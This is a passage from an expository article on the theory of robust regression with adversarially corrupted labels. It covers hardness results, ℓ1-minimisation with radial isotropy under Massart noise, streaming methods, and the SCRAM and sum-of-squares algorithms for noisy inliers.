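Johan Håstad had proved a similar theorem in 1997 for arithmetic modulo a prime p, but it does not transfer directly to real numbers. The equation x + y − z = c (mod p) can be rewritten as x + y − z − pw = c with an extra unknown w, but if w can be any real number, some w satisfies the equation for every x, y and z. O'Donnell, Wu and Zhou, in *Hardness of Max-2Lin and Max-3Lin over integers, reals, and large cyclic groups*, later found a simpler proof for the reals, which enlarges the range of the integers in Håstad's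 construction so that sums rarely wrap around.

### Finding a hyperplane that contains most of the points

An example (x, y) is a point in D = d + 1 dimensions, and the clean examples all lie on the hyperplane w\*·x − y = 0. Regression with corrupted labels is therefore a case of robust subspace recovery, which means finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains many of the given points. Khachiyan proved in 1995 that it is NP-hard to find a hyperplane that contains a (1 − ε)(D − 1)/D share of the points.

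The problem becomes easier if the points have no accidental linear dependences. Hardt and Moitra (2013), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery*, assume that any D points are linearly independent exactly when at most k of them are inliers, where k is the dimension of the subspace. Their algorithm draws D points at random until it finds a linearly dependent set. The dependence can involve only inliers, so it reveals the subspace. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if more than a k/D fraction of the points are inliers.

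For a subspace of half the full dimension, the algorithm tolerates almost 50% outliers. In regression, the subspace has dimension k = D − 1, so the noise rate must be below 1/(d + 1), which is 4.8% for d = 20 and 0.2% for d = 500. All D points in the draw must then be inliers, so the method is no better than picking examples at random, which works only if they are all clean. The assumption also restricts how the adversary can corrupt the labels. If d + 1 corrupted examples fit a second linear function, they are linearly dependent and the assumption fails.

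Hardt and Moitra give evidence that no efficient algorithm can get below the k/D threshold. Their argument assumes the small-set expansion conjecture, which implies that it is hard to tell whether a graph has a small group of vertices with few edges leaving it. Their reduction turns each edge into a vector that is zero except for random entries at the coordinates of its two endpoints. If a group contains a δ fraction of the vertices and few edges leave it, the edges inside it produce nearly a δ fraction of all the vectors, but these vectors span at most δD dimensions.

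This evidence has limited bearing on regression because it concerns subspaces whose dimension is a fixed fraction of D, not hyperplanes. The hardness results for hyperplanes assume P ≠ NP instead. The vectors in the reduction also have only two nonzero entries and usually aren't in general position, so they don't satisfy the algorithm's assumption. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work improved on Hardt and Moitra's condition for randomly perturbed data.

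Gao and colleagues also give what they believe is the first polynomial-time guarantee without assumptions on the inliers or outliers. If a subspace of dimension (1 − 8γ)D contains all but an α fraction of the points, their algorithm finds a subspace of dimension at most (1 − γ)D that is close to all but an O(α/γ) fraction. Applying this to a hyperplane requires γ ≤ 1/(8D), so for regression the guarantee is useful only at noise rates of order 1/D or less.

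### ReLU regression

Fitting a ReLU to clean labels is easy. A positive label y gives the equation w·x = y, a zero label gives the inequality w·x ≤ 0, and linear programming handles both. With corrupted labels, even least squares is NP-hard for a single ReLU, as Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*. Their theorem does not specify a noise rate or input distribution.

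They reduce from set cover, which asks whether k of the given sets together contain every element of a universe. The ReLU has a weight w_S for each set S and two extra weights. One example keeps the first extra weight, w₁, close to 1, and k + 1 identical examples keep the second, w₀, close to a tiny number τ. The other examples are of two types:

- For each element, an example with label 0 fits only if w₁ plus the weights of all sets containing that element is at most zero. At least one of those sets must therefore have a clearly negative weight.
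- For each set, an example with label τ fits only if max(0, w₀ + w_S) = τ. If w_S is clearly negative, the left side is 0 and the squared error is τ².

Each set used in the cover therefore adds τ² to the squared error, and some weights achieve a total squared error of at most kτ² if and only if k sets cover the universe. A second reduction shows that, with m examples, it is NP-hard even to approximate the minimum error within a factor of (dm)^(1/(log log(dm))^O(1)), which is almost a power of the size of the data.

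These theorems concern squared error on the observed labels, so they do not show that recovering the clean function is hard. The results on linear equations can be used to show this for ReLUs. If c is positive, max(0, w·x) = c holds exactly when w·x = c, and multiplying an equation with a negative c by −1 makes c positive. In the construction by O'Donnell and colleagues, c is zero in only a 1/q share of the equations, where q is an arbitrarily large constant. Dropping those equations leaves a system that is hard for ReLUs.

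ReLU regression is easier when all inputs and weights have length at most 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that gets within ε of the lowest average squared error in time 2^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in the size of the data. This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the running time grows exponentially as ε shrinks. The paper also shows that, under a new hypothesis about finding dense subgraphs, no algorithm that outputs a ReLU can reduce the exponent to a lower order than 1/ε². Earlier algorithms take time 2^O(1/ε), but they can output functions that are not ReLUs.

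### What the hard instances look like

The main assumptions behind these results had not been refuted as of late 2026. In November 2026, Fan used the theorems of Arora and colleagues to prove that correcting errors in a table of distances is hard, assuming P ≠ NP or that NP has no quasipolynomial-time algorithms. Gao and colleagues still treated small-set expansion as an open conjecture in December 2025, but the hardness of linear regression does not depend on it.

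NP-hardness shows only that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. The hard regression instances have inputs with three nonzero entries, arranged to encode a colouring puzzle. Hardt and Moitra describe the instances from such reductions as quite far from what one would expect in real data. The case for hardness on well-spread inputs, including Gaussian ones, needs other arguments.

The pattern of corruption is equally contrived. In Guruswami and Raghavendra's construction, a perfect colouring fails an equation when the random changes to y′ affect the entry for the correct colour, so which labels are wrong depends on the hidden solution.

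A Massart adversary cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a learner draws examples at random from a hard system of m equations with distinct inputs. Each equation has the same label every time it is drawn, so any equation that the true function violates always has the wrong label, which Massart noise does not allow. Under Massart noise, the learner could recover the clean labels by majority vote over repeated draws and then solve the system by Gaussian elimination, using a number of draws polynomial in m and 1/(1 − 2η).

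If each equation appears only once, the learner can't take majority votes, but the adversary still needs to control particular labels. Suppose the true function violates ten equations in a system of 1,000. A Massart adversary with η = 0.1 controls all ten of those labels with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so it almost certainly can't copy a given hard system. This doesn't prove that every regression problem with Massart noise is easy. Proving that requires an algorithm that works for inputs it may see only once.

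## How can a linear function be recovered exactly under Massart noise?

Diakonikolas and colleagues give such an algorithm in the 2022 paper. It first rescales the examples so that none has too much influence, and then finds the weights with the smallest total absolute error. If the inliers fit the true function exactly, the algorithm is very likely to output w\* itself.

### From the median to least absolute error

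At a single input, the median label minimises the total absolute error, and it is correct if most of the labels are. Suppose three of five labels have the correct value 7. Moving the prediction away from 7 by t raises the error on each of those three by t and lowers the error on each of the other two by at most t.

Least absolute error regression, or ℓ1-minimisation, extends this idea to examples with different inputs by choosing the weights w that minimise Σ |yᵢ − w·xᵢ|. Linear programming can solve this problem. The program adds an unknown uᵢ for each example, requires uᵢ to be at least yᵢ − w·xᵢ and at least w·xᵢ − yᵢ, and minimises the sum of the uᵢ.

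When the weights change by r, the prediction for example i changes by |r·xᵢ|. Call this amount the pull of the example in direction r. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that ℓ1-minimisation returns w\* if the inliers have more total pull than the corrupted examples in every direction, so that for every nonzero r

Σ over inliers |r·xᵢ| > Σ over corrupted examples |r·xᵢ|.

The proof repeats the argument for the five labels. Moving from w\* to w\* + r raises the error on each inlier from 0 to |r·xᵢ|. On a corrupted example, the error changes from |eᵢ| to |eᵢ − r·xᵢ|, where eᵢ = yᵢ − w\*·xᵢ. By the triangle inequality, it falls by at most |r·xᵢ|. The total error therefore rises by at least the sum of |r·xᵢ| over the inliers minus the same sum over the corrupted examples. This difference is positive, so every other choice of weights has a larger total error than w\*.

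With enough data under Massart noise, w\* is also the ℓ0-minimiser, so a linear program solves a problem that is NP-hard in general.

The condition on the pulls cannot be weakened. If the corrupted examples have more pull than the inliers in some direction r, an adversary can give them the labels (w\* + r)·xᵢ. The weights w\* + r then fit every corrupted example, so the total error of these weights is the inliers' pull. The total error of w\* is the corrupted examples' pull, which is larger, so w\* does not minimize the total error.

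The six examples used earlier to show that least squares fails, with true weights (2, 1), violate the condition. In the direction (1, 1), the four inliers have pulls of 1, 1, 2 and 0, a total of 4, while the two corrupted examples have pulls of 3 each, a total of 6. ℓ1-minimisation returns the weights (6, 5), which have a total absolute error of 16, compared with 24 for the true weights.

### Why a finite sample can fail

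Under Massart noise, an example's pull in a direction r, |r·x|, depends only on the input, so corrupted examples account for at most an η share of the expected pull in any direction. The condition therefore holds in expectation for every input distribution not contained in a hyperplane through the origin. It can fail on a finite sample if a few examples account for most of the pull.

Suppose the true slope is 1 and the sample has 99 clean points at x = 0.01 and one point at x = 10, which the adversary has relabelled −10. The total absolute error of a slope w is

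0.99 |w − 1| + 10 |w + 1|.

ℓ1-minimisation returns the slope −1 because its error is 1.98, while the true slope's error is 20. The adversary needs control of only one particular label, and it gets that control with probability η.

Enough data would help, because the sample would contain many points at x = 10, most of them clean. But if such points make up only a millionth of the distribution, the learner needs millions of examples. The sample size that plain ℓ1-minimisation needs therefore depends on how concentrated the inputs are.

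Rescaling avoids this. If y = w\*·x, the equation still holds after dividing both x and y by the length of x, so inliers remain inliers. In the example, the 99 clean points become (1, 1) and the corrupted one becomes (1, −1). The total error is now 99 |w − 1| + |w + 1|, and ℓ1-minimisation returns the correct slope.

The same step also works on the six-example data set. Once every input has length 1, the inliers' pull in the direction (1, 1) is about 3.41 and the corrupted examples' pull is about 2.68. The condition also holds in all other directions, so the linear program returns (2, 1).

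### Radial isotropy

In two or more dimensions, one input can outweigh all the others in some direction even when every input has unit length. Take 99 inputs of the form (1, t), with t evenly spaced between −0.01 and 0.01, and one input at (0, 1). All have length almost exactly 1. In the direction (0, 1), the 99 inputs have a total pull of only 0.5, while the last one has a pull of 1, so an adversary that controls its label can change the answer.

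Stretching the second coordinate before rescaling the inputs to unit length fixes this. A stretch by a factor of about 230 raises the total pull of the 99 inputs in that direction to about 65, while the pull of the last input is still 1.

Stretching is harmless for the same reason as rescaling. If A is an invertible symmetric matrix, then w\*·x = (A⁻¹w\*)·(Ax). The learner can replace every x with Ax, find the weights A⁻¹w\* of the transformed problem, and multiply them by A to get w\*.

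Inputs are in radial isotropic position if each has length 1 and the average of (v·xᵢ)² equals 1/d for every unit vector v. For a unit vector r, each example's pull |r·xᵢ| is at most 1, so it is at least as large as its square. With m examples, the total pull is therefore at least Σ (r·xᵢ)² = m/d, so no example has more than a d/m share of it in any direction.

The matrix A depends only on the inputs, so after the transformation the adversary can still corrupt each label with probability at most η. With m examples in d dimensions, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the corrupted examples account for half or more of the pull in a given direction with probability at most exp(−(1 − 2η)²m/(2d)). For d = 20 and η = 0.1, 288 examples keep this probability below 1%.

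The condition must hold in all directions at once, which takes more data. With about d/ε² examples, the average pull of the inliers is within about ε of its expected value in every direction, and the same is true of the corrupted examples. The inliers' expected lead is at least of order (1 − 2η)/d, so ε must be of this order, which gives a sample size of order d³/(1 − 2η)², up to logarithmic factors. The sample size has the same order under an approximate version of radial isotropy, in which the average of (v·xᵢ)² is at least 1/(2d).

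The assumption of random placement matters only in this last step. If an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, the corrupted examples can have a total pull of up to ηm, which is guaranteed to be less than half of m/d only when η < 1/(2d). An adversary can reach this limit when the inputs are spread equally over the d coordinate axes. These inputs are in radial isotropic position, and corrupting half of the examples on one axis takes only a 1/(2d) share of the labels. For d = 20 that is 2.5% of the labels, whereas under Massart noise the algorithm works at any rate below 50%.

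### When radial isotropic position exists

Some data sets have no such transformation. Suppose a subspace of dimension k contains more than a k/d share of the inputs. A linear map sends it to another subspace of dimension k, and rescaling the inputs to unit length keeps them inside it. The squared length of the projection onto this new subspace, averaged over all inputs, is then at least the share inside it, which is more than k/d. Radial isotropy requires this average to be exactly k/d.

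Diakonikolas and colleagues use a result of Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan, who showed that a transformation exists, to any desired accuracy, if and only if every k-dimensional subspace contains at most a k/d fraction of the points. Inputs in general position meet this condition because a k-dimensional subspace contains at most k of them.

To compute the transformation, Hardt and Moitra use a convex program due to Barthe. Give each input a number tᵢ, let U = Σ e^(tᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, and set A = U^(−1/2). This choice makes the sum of e^(tᵢ)(Axᵢ)(Axᵢ)ᵀ equal to the identity matrix. It is the equation for radial isotropy if e^(tᵢ) = d/(m‖Axᵢ‖²) for every i. These are exactly the conditions for a maximum of

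(d/m) Σ tᵢ − log det U,

which is a concave function of the tᵢ. Hardt and Moitra prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the maximum when it exists. If a subspace is overweight, the function has no upper bound.

The learner also needs a method for data with an overweight subspace. *Forster Decomposition and Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Tzamos, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that always finds a subspace V containing at least a dim(V)/d share of the nonzero inputs, and a transformation that puts the inputs in V into approximate radial isotropic position within V. If the whole data set can be transformed, V may be the entire space.

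### The full algorithm and its guarantee

The regression algorithm splits the problem at V and solves the parts in turn:

1. Find V and the matrix A for the inputs in V.
2. Replace each example (x, y) in V with (Ax/‖Ax‖, y/‖Ax‖), and use linear programming to find the weights ŵ with the least total absolute error. The part of w\* that lies in V is Aŵ.
3. Stop if V is the whole space. Otherwise, for each input outside V, subtract from its label the amount that Aŵ predicts, and keep only the part of the input perpendicular to V.
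4. Repeat the procedure on these reduced examples, and add the resulting weights to Aŵ.

For example, suppose most inputs in the plane lie on the horizontal axis, and we find from them that the first weight is 2. Subtracting the first coordinate's contribution from the label of an inlier with input (3, 2) and label 8 leaves an example with input 2 and label 8 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the second weight is 1. The subtraction does not change which examples are inliers, and the positions of the corrupted labels are as random as before.

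Each part also receives enough data. A problem in k dimensions needs about k³ examples, ignoring the noise rate. If the algorithm starts with d³ examples, a k-dimensional V contains at least (k/d) × d³ = kd² of them, which is at least k³. Ensuring enough examples outside V requires a separate assumption, because V could contain nearly the whole sample.

This assumption is that every hyperplane through the origin misses at least a fraction ρ of the input distribution, where ρ is the anti-concentration parameter. In the 100-point example with two possible slopes, ρ is 0.1 because only a tenth of the inputs are nonzero. If the algorithm starts with d³/ρ examples, about (d − k)d² of them lie outside a k-dimensional V, which is enough for the remaining d − k dimensions.

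The paper's theorem for linear regression combines these steps into an algorithm that outputs w\* with probability at least 9/10, given order d³/(ρ(1 − 2η)²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 20, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this is 125,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, b, 1/ρ and 1/(1 − 2η), where b bounds the number of bits in the examples and weights.

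Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If all the inputs lie in one hyperplane through the origin, adding a vector perpendicular to that hyperplane to w\* changes none of the labels, so no amount of data can distinguish w\* from the new vector. When ρ is positive but tiny, recovery is possible but requires many examples, because few of them provide information about some direction.

The guarantee does not depend on the size of w\* or of the corruptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues contrast this with the regression algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which also handles observation noise. When the inliers are exact, that algorithm's error bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

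### Accurate predictions without anti-concentration

If ρ is zero or unknown, the learner can still find weights that predict the true value exactly on all but an ε share of inputs. The second algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues does this for linear functions under any input distribution. It needs on the order of d⁴b³/(ε³(1 − 2η)²) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

This algorithm deletes outliers instead of rescaling. An input x is a β-outlier if, for some direction v, (v·x)² is more than β times its average. A procedure by Dunagan and Vempala removes a small share of the distribution and leaves no β-outliers for a β of order db/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm then runs ℓ1-minimisation on the remaining examples.

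The sample size depends on b because the learner deletes points. For example, if one-dimensional inputs take the ten values 1, 10, 100, up to 10⁹ equally often, the square of the largest is about ten times the average square. If the learner deletes all inputs of that size, the square of the next largest is about nine times the new average. With more bits there can be more such levels. The Forster decomposition paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues notes that Dunagan and Vempala proved some dependence on b unavoidable for any method that only deletes points and applies linear maps. Their lower bound does not apply to methods that also rescale individual points, which in one dimension gives every nonzero input the same size in a single step.

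Computing the rescaling still took time that depended on b. *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (2022) removes this dependence with a randomised algorithm. For n points and accuracy ε, the algorithm finds a suitable subspace and transformation using a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in d, n and 1/ε. This speeds up preparing the data but not solving the linear program that follows.

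### Extending the method to ReLUs

The condition on pulls has a version for ReLUs, under which the true function again has the least absolute error. Finding that function is harder because the loss is no longer convex. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss |1 − max(0, w)| is 1 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1. A convex function with those values would be at most 0.5 at w = 0, but the loss there is 1.

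Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore search for w\* with the ellipsoid method instead of minimising the loss. The method maintains an ellipsoid that contains w\* and whose centre, w₀, is the current guess. Each step requires a hyperplane that separates w₀ from w\*. The method discards the part of the ellipsoid on w₀'s side, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

To find the hyperplane, the algorithm uses only the active examples, those with w₀·x > 0. On an example with negative w₀·x, the predicted value stays at zero when w₀ changes slightly, so the example gives no direction for improvement. Over the active examples, the algorithm computes

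g = Σ sign(w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is the gradient of their total absolute error.

For an active inlier, w₀·x − y has the same sign as (w₀ − w\*)·x. If w₀·x is greater than y, it is also greater than w\*·x, because y = max(0, w\*·x) is never below w\*·x. If w₀·x is less than y, then y is positive and equals w\*·x, so w₀·x is also less than w\*·x. Each active inlier therefore adds |(w₀ − w\*)·x| to the product (w₀ − w\*)·g, and each corrupted example subtracts at most |(w₀ − w\*)·x|. If the total of |(w₀ − w\*)·x| is larger over the active inliers than over the corrupted examples, the product is positive and w\* satisfies g·w\* < g·w₀.

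As before, the algorithm uses radial isotropy to meet this condition. Each guess has its own set of active examples, so the algorithm computes a new transformation every time. It then finds the hyperplane in the transformed space and maps it back. The loss function changes from one guess to the next, which would be a problem for ordinary gradient descent, but the ellipsoid method only needs each hyperplane to keep w\* on the correct side. When an overweight subspace prevents rescaling, the algorithm looks for a hyperplane first within that subspace and then in the perpendicular directions.

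The algorithm can use the same sample for every guess. Halfspaces can split m inputs in at most about m^(d+1) ways, so there are only that many sets of active examples, and a union bound over them adds only logarithmic factors to the sample size. Because w\* has a limited number of bits, the search can stop after a polynomial number of steps, when it is close enough to identify w\* exactly.

The theorem for ReLUs assumes that every halfspace through the origin contains at least a λ share of the inputs, and that within each halfspace, every hyperplane through the origin misses at least a ρ share. The algorithm then finds w\* in polynomial time with probability at least 9/10, using on the order of d³/(ρλ²(1 − 2η)²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Some condition on halfspaces is necessary because if no input has w\*·x ≥ 0, every clean label is zero, and w\* and 2w\* produce identical data.

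When these assumptions fail, a learner could still try to predict most of the clean labels correctly. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can do this for ReLUs. They suspect but have not proved that the problem is computationally hard in full generality. Their algorithm for linear functions does not settle the question, because ℓ1-minimisation is not a linear program for ReLUs.

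### Faster methods for streamed data

Later algorithms for well-spread inputs are simpler. They process examples as they arrive, without storing the data set, and approach w\* step by step.

Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent for streaming linear and rectified linear systems*, analyse a method that updates its estimate w after each example by

w ← w + s · sign(y − w·x) · x,

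where s is a step size that shrinks by a constant factor each time. The update uses only the sign of the error, so a label of a million moves the estimate no further than a label that is slightly too high.

The convergence argument is again a contest between inliers and corrupted examples. Let z = w\* − w, and let every input have length 1. A clean example changes the squared distance to w\* by s² − 2s|z·x|, and a corrupted one changes it by at most s² + 2s|z·x|. The average change is therefore at most

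s² − 2s(1 − 2η) E|z·x|.

For well-spread inputs, E|z·x| is at least a constant times ‖z‖/√d. The estimate improves on average as long as the step size s is small compared with (1 − 2η)‖z‖/√d, so s must shrink along with the error ‖z‖.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, for every noise rate η below 1/2, the distance to w\* after T steps is with high probability at most exp(−cT(1 − 2η)²/(d log²T)), apart from a smaller factor, where c is a constant. This rate is only logarithmically slower than that of comparable methods on clean data. The user must choose T in advance and know an upper bound on the length of w\*.

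The inputs must have unit length and equal spread in every direction, which the 2022 algorithm achieves by rescaling them. For ReLUs, it is enough to also assume that the input distribution is symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally likely. The result therefore does not solve the open ReLU problem.

The Kaczmarz method, from 1937, takes one equation at a time and moves the estimate to the nearest point that satisfies it. For an input of length 1, the update is w ← w − (w·x − y)x. The method works well on clean data, but a single label corrupted to a million would throw the estimate far off. Quantile randomised Kaczmarz skips equations with unusually large errors.

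Battaglia, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise*, analyse a version that draws D + 1 new examples at each step. It computes the current estimate's absolute error on D of them and sets the threshold at a quantile of those errors, such as the 75th percentile. It then updates on the remaining example only if the error there is at most the threshold.

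Their theorem assumes that inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and that the noise rate is small enough. After T steps, the expected squared distance to w\* is at most (1 − c/d)^T times its initial value, where c > 0 depends on the noise rate, the quantile and D. The expectation excludes runs in which the threshold becomes too high just before a corrupted update. A D of order log T keeps the probability of such runs low. At a noise rate of 1% and a quantile of 0.75, D = 25 is enough to keep this probability at most 10% over 20,000 steps.

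The proof can handle noise rates up to about 6.9%, with a quantile of 0.85. Under oblivious noise, the limit is about 32%. An adversary that sees the current estimate can choose a label that moves the estimate in the wrong direction but has an error just small enough to pass the filter. Battaglia and colleagues compare the 6.9% with an earlier estimate of 0.5%, but that estimate applies to corruptions in arbitrary positions, which are harder to withstand.

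The 6.9% limit comes from the analysis, and the method may work at higher rates. Its guarantee falls so far short of 50% because a clean example moves the estimate only by its own error, which is often well below the threshold, while the adversary can make every corrupted step as long as the threshold allows. In the method of Jeong and colleagues, clean and corrupted examples move the estimate by the same distance, so a clean majority is enough.

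## What can be achieved when the uncorrupted labels are noisy too?

Most measurements have some error, so inlier labels usually have the form w\*·x + ξ, where ξ is random noise of typical size σ. The goal is then to make the clean loss small, not to recover w\* exactly. Chen and colleagues achieve this in polynomial time for arbitrary inputs of length at most 1. Their main algorithm, SCRAM (spectrally regularized alternating minimization), uses weighted least squares instead of least absolute error. They also prove that minimising a convex loss cannot match SCRAM's guarantee.

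### Why the error should depend on σ and not on R

Let R be an upper bound on the length of w\*, and therefore on the size of any true prediction. R can be far larger than σ. For example, a robotic arm may need much more torque for some movements than for others, even though the torque for any one movement is quite predictable.

Suppose every input is x = 1, the true value is 100, σ is 1, and the adversary replaces 10% of the labels with −100. Least squares predicts the mean label, which is 80, so its error is 20. The median label is about 99.86, so its error is 0.14. If the true value were 1,000 and the corrupted labels were −1,000, the mean would be off by 200, while the median would still be off by 0.14.

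The median thus reaches the ησ limit described earlier. Matching that limit is difficult when no input repeats, because the median needs several labels for the same input. If σ is about as large as R, ordinary least squares is close to optimal, so the problem is interesting only when σ is much smaller than R.

### Alternating between weights and least squares

SCRAM gives each example a weight aᵢ between 0 (dropped) and 1 (kept). It looks for weights aᵢ and a vector w that minimise

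(1/n) Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)².

The aᵢ must add up to at least about (1 − η)n, and w can have length at most R. These two conditions are not enough. In the earlier data set, 90 points are at x = 0 and ten are at x = 1, the true slope is 10 and the noise rate is 0.1. If the adversary changes one label at x = 1 to −10, the learner, which may drop up to ten labels, can reach zero error in two ways. It can drop the changed label and get a slope of 10, or drop the nine clean labels at x = 1 and get a slope of −10.

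Chen and colleagues therefore add a condition on the covariance. For every direction v,

(1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)(v·xᵢ)² ≤ η · (1/n) Σ (v·xᵢ)² + α‖v‖²,

where α is a small slack. The learner can drop at most an η share of the covariance in any direction. In the example, this means only one of the ten labels at x = 1, apart from the slack. A slope of −10 then leaves at least eight clean labels with errors of 20.

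The objective is not convex in w and the weights together, but each is easy to optimise when the other is fixed. The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Keep w fixed and find the best weights aᵢ. This is a semidefinite program, which extends linear programming to conditions that must hold in every direction at once. It can be solved in polynomial time.
3. Keep the weights fixed and find the best w by weighted least squares.
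4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective falls by less than a small tolerance.

In the example, all ten labels at x = 1 have an error of 10 when w = 0, so the program can't use the errors to choose which one to drop. If it removes a weight of 0.1 from each, least squares gives a slope of 8. The corrupted label then has an error of 18 and the clean ones have errors of 2, so the program drops the corrupted label, and the next slope is 10.

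The algorithm's covariance condition relies on the corruptions being placed at random. If aᵢ is 1 for inliers and 0 for corrupted examples, the condition becomes the covariance property that Massart noise guarantees with high probability, so the correct weights are among those the program allows. An adversary that could choose the positions could corrupt all ten labels at x = 1, and the condition would then rule out the correct weights.

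### Why every stopping point is accurate

Alternating minimisation often stops at a poor solution, but Chen and colleagues prove that when η < 1/3, every point where SCRAM can stop has a small clean loss. The sketch below leaves out the slack and the terms that vanish as n grows.

Let r = w\* − w, let D² be the clean squared loss of w, and let s = σ√ln(1/η), which is roughly the size of the largest η share of the noise terms. Because w is the result of a least-squares step, moving it slightly towards w\* cannot lower the weighted error. This means that

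(1/n) Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)(r·xᵢ) ≤ 0.

On an inlier, yᵢ − w·xᵢ equals r·xᵢ + ξᵢ, so the sum contains the squares (r·xᵢ)², which average D² over all examples. The corrupted examples account for at most ηD² because their positions are random, and the weights remove at most another ηD² by the covariance condition, so at least (1 − 2η)D² remains. The noise terms nearly cancel over all the inliers but may not cancel over those the program keeps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise that doesn't cancel adds an error of at most order ηsD.

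The corrupted examples have arbitrary labels, but the program's weights minimize the objective for w, so the objective is no higher than it would be with the correct weights. The squared error on the corrupted examples the program kept is therefore at most the squared error on the inliers it dropped, which is about ηD² plus noise of order ηs². By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the corrupted examples can change the sum by at most ηD² plus a term of order ηsD.

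The inliers' contribution cannot exceed what the corrupted examples and the noise can cancel, so

(1 − 3η)D ≤ C · ησ√ln(1/η)

for some constant C.

### How good the guarantee is

The root-mean-square clean error is thus at most of order ησ√ln(1/η), plus terms that vanish with more data. This matches the lower bound to within a factor of √ln(1/η), which is about 2.1 at η = 0.01.

R appears only in the vanishing terms, but some of these shrink slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are

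- η^(3/8) √(Rσ) / n^(1/8),
- η^(1/4) R / n^(1/4),
- the smaller of σ√(d/n) and √(Rσ) / n^(1/4).

Least squares has an error of the last kind even on uncorrupted data. None of the terms has to grow with d, except by logarithmic factors, so the method also works with kernels, which represent inputs by very many or infinitely many features.

For η = 0.1 and R = 10σ, the first of these terms falls below ησ after about 10⁹ examples. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far less data. But the earlier example with one input per coordinate shows that R cannot disappear completely from the bound for a finite sample.

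Chen and colleagues also cover other kinds of noise. If the noise never exceeds σ, the logarithmic factor disappears. If it has finite variance but possibly heavy tails, the leading term becomes order √η · σ. At η = 0.01 that is 0.1σ, compared with about 0.02σ for Gaussian noise. The proof for heavy tails treats clean labels with very large noise as corrupted, and these extra corruptions also fall at random because the noise is independent of the inputs. If the true function is slightly nonlinear, differing from a linear function by at most b, the distance from the best linear predictor grows by order √η · b.

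### From one third to one half

The limit of 1/3 is inherent to alternating minimisation. Suppose 1,000 examples have x = 1 and a true label of 10, and the adversary changes 400 of the labels to −9. At the starting point w = 0, the corrupted labels have the smaller errors, so the program drops 400 clean ones. Least squares on the remaining 200 clean and 400 corrupted labels gives w ≈ −2.7. The clean labels now have even larger errors, so the program drops 400 of them again. The algorithm therefore stops at −2.7, although a majority vote over the labels would have given 10.

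Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure at exactly η = 1/3 with Gaussian inputs, where the corrupted labels follow a false linear function. The weights keep all the corrupted examples and a random half of the clean ones. The paper identifies the bad solution as the false function, but least squares on this equal mix gives the midpoint between the true and false functions. Neither step of the algorithm can improve on that midpoint.

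In the 1,000-label example, the correct answer still has a lower objective than the point where the algorithm stops. Finding the global minimum would be enough at any noise rate below 1/2. At the global minimum, w has no more squared error on the kept examples than w\* has on the inliers. The dropped inliers add about ηD² plus noise to the squared error of w. But over all the inliers, the squared error of w exceeds that of w\* by about (1 − η)D², so (1 − 2η)D² is at most of order σ², apart from logarithms.

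To use this argument efficiently, Chen and colleagues replace the problem with a degree-4 sum-of-squares relaxation. The relaxation assigns a number to every product of up to four of the unknowns (w and the weights), instead of choosing the unknowns directly. It treats each number as if it were the product's average over a collection of solutions. The numbers must satisfy some of the rules that true averages do, such as that the average of a square is never negative. Finding the best numbers is a semidefinite program.

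Any actual solution gives a valid set of numbers, so the relaxation's minimum is no higher than the objective at the correct answer. The argument about the global minimum uses only polynomial inequalities of degree at most four, so it also applies to these numbers. The algorithm outputs the numbers assigned to the coordinates of w.

SCRAM covers noise rates below 0.3, and the relaxation covers rates from 0.3 up to 1/2, where ησ and σ differ only by a constant factor. An error of order σ therefore has the right dependence on the noise in this higher range. The bound grows roughly like 1/(1 − 2η) as η approaches 1/2. The running time is polynomial but impractical, since 1,000 unknowns require tracking about 4 × 10¹⁰ products.

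### Why convex losses pay for a large R

Statisticians usually handle bad labels by minimising a convex loss that grows slowly for large errors, such as absolute error or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Chen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional problem in which minimising any convex loss gives a predictor whose clean squared loss is at least order η³Rσ.

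Let σ = 1 and w\* = 0. Almost all inputs are at 1/R, and a fraction η/(10R) are at −1. The adversary changes the labels it controls at 1/R to R + 1 and doesn't change any labels at −1. With η = 0.1 and R = 1,000, one input in 100,000 is at −1.

For absolute error, let u = w/R be the prediction at the common inputs. Raising u toward the corrupted labels lowers their contribution to the average loss at a rate of 0.1. The uncorrupted labels at 1/R lie on both sides of u, so their contribution rises at a rate of only 0.9 × (2Φ(u) − 1), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The contribution from the rare inputs rises at a rate of at most 0.01. The rates balance at u ≈ 0.126.

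Here w is 126, so the prediction is wrong by only 0.126 at the common inputs but by 126 at the rare ones. The common inputs contribute 0.016 to the clean squared loss and the rare ones 0.158. If R were ten times larger, the rare inputs would contribute ten times as much. More data does not help, because these figures describe the whole distribution, not a sample.

| Method | Resulting w | Clean squared loss |
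|---|---|---|
| Least squares, with w limited to 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Least absolute error | 126 | 0.17 |
| Least absolute error after rescaling inputs to length 1 | 140 | 0.21 |
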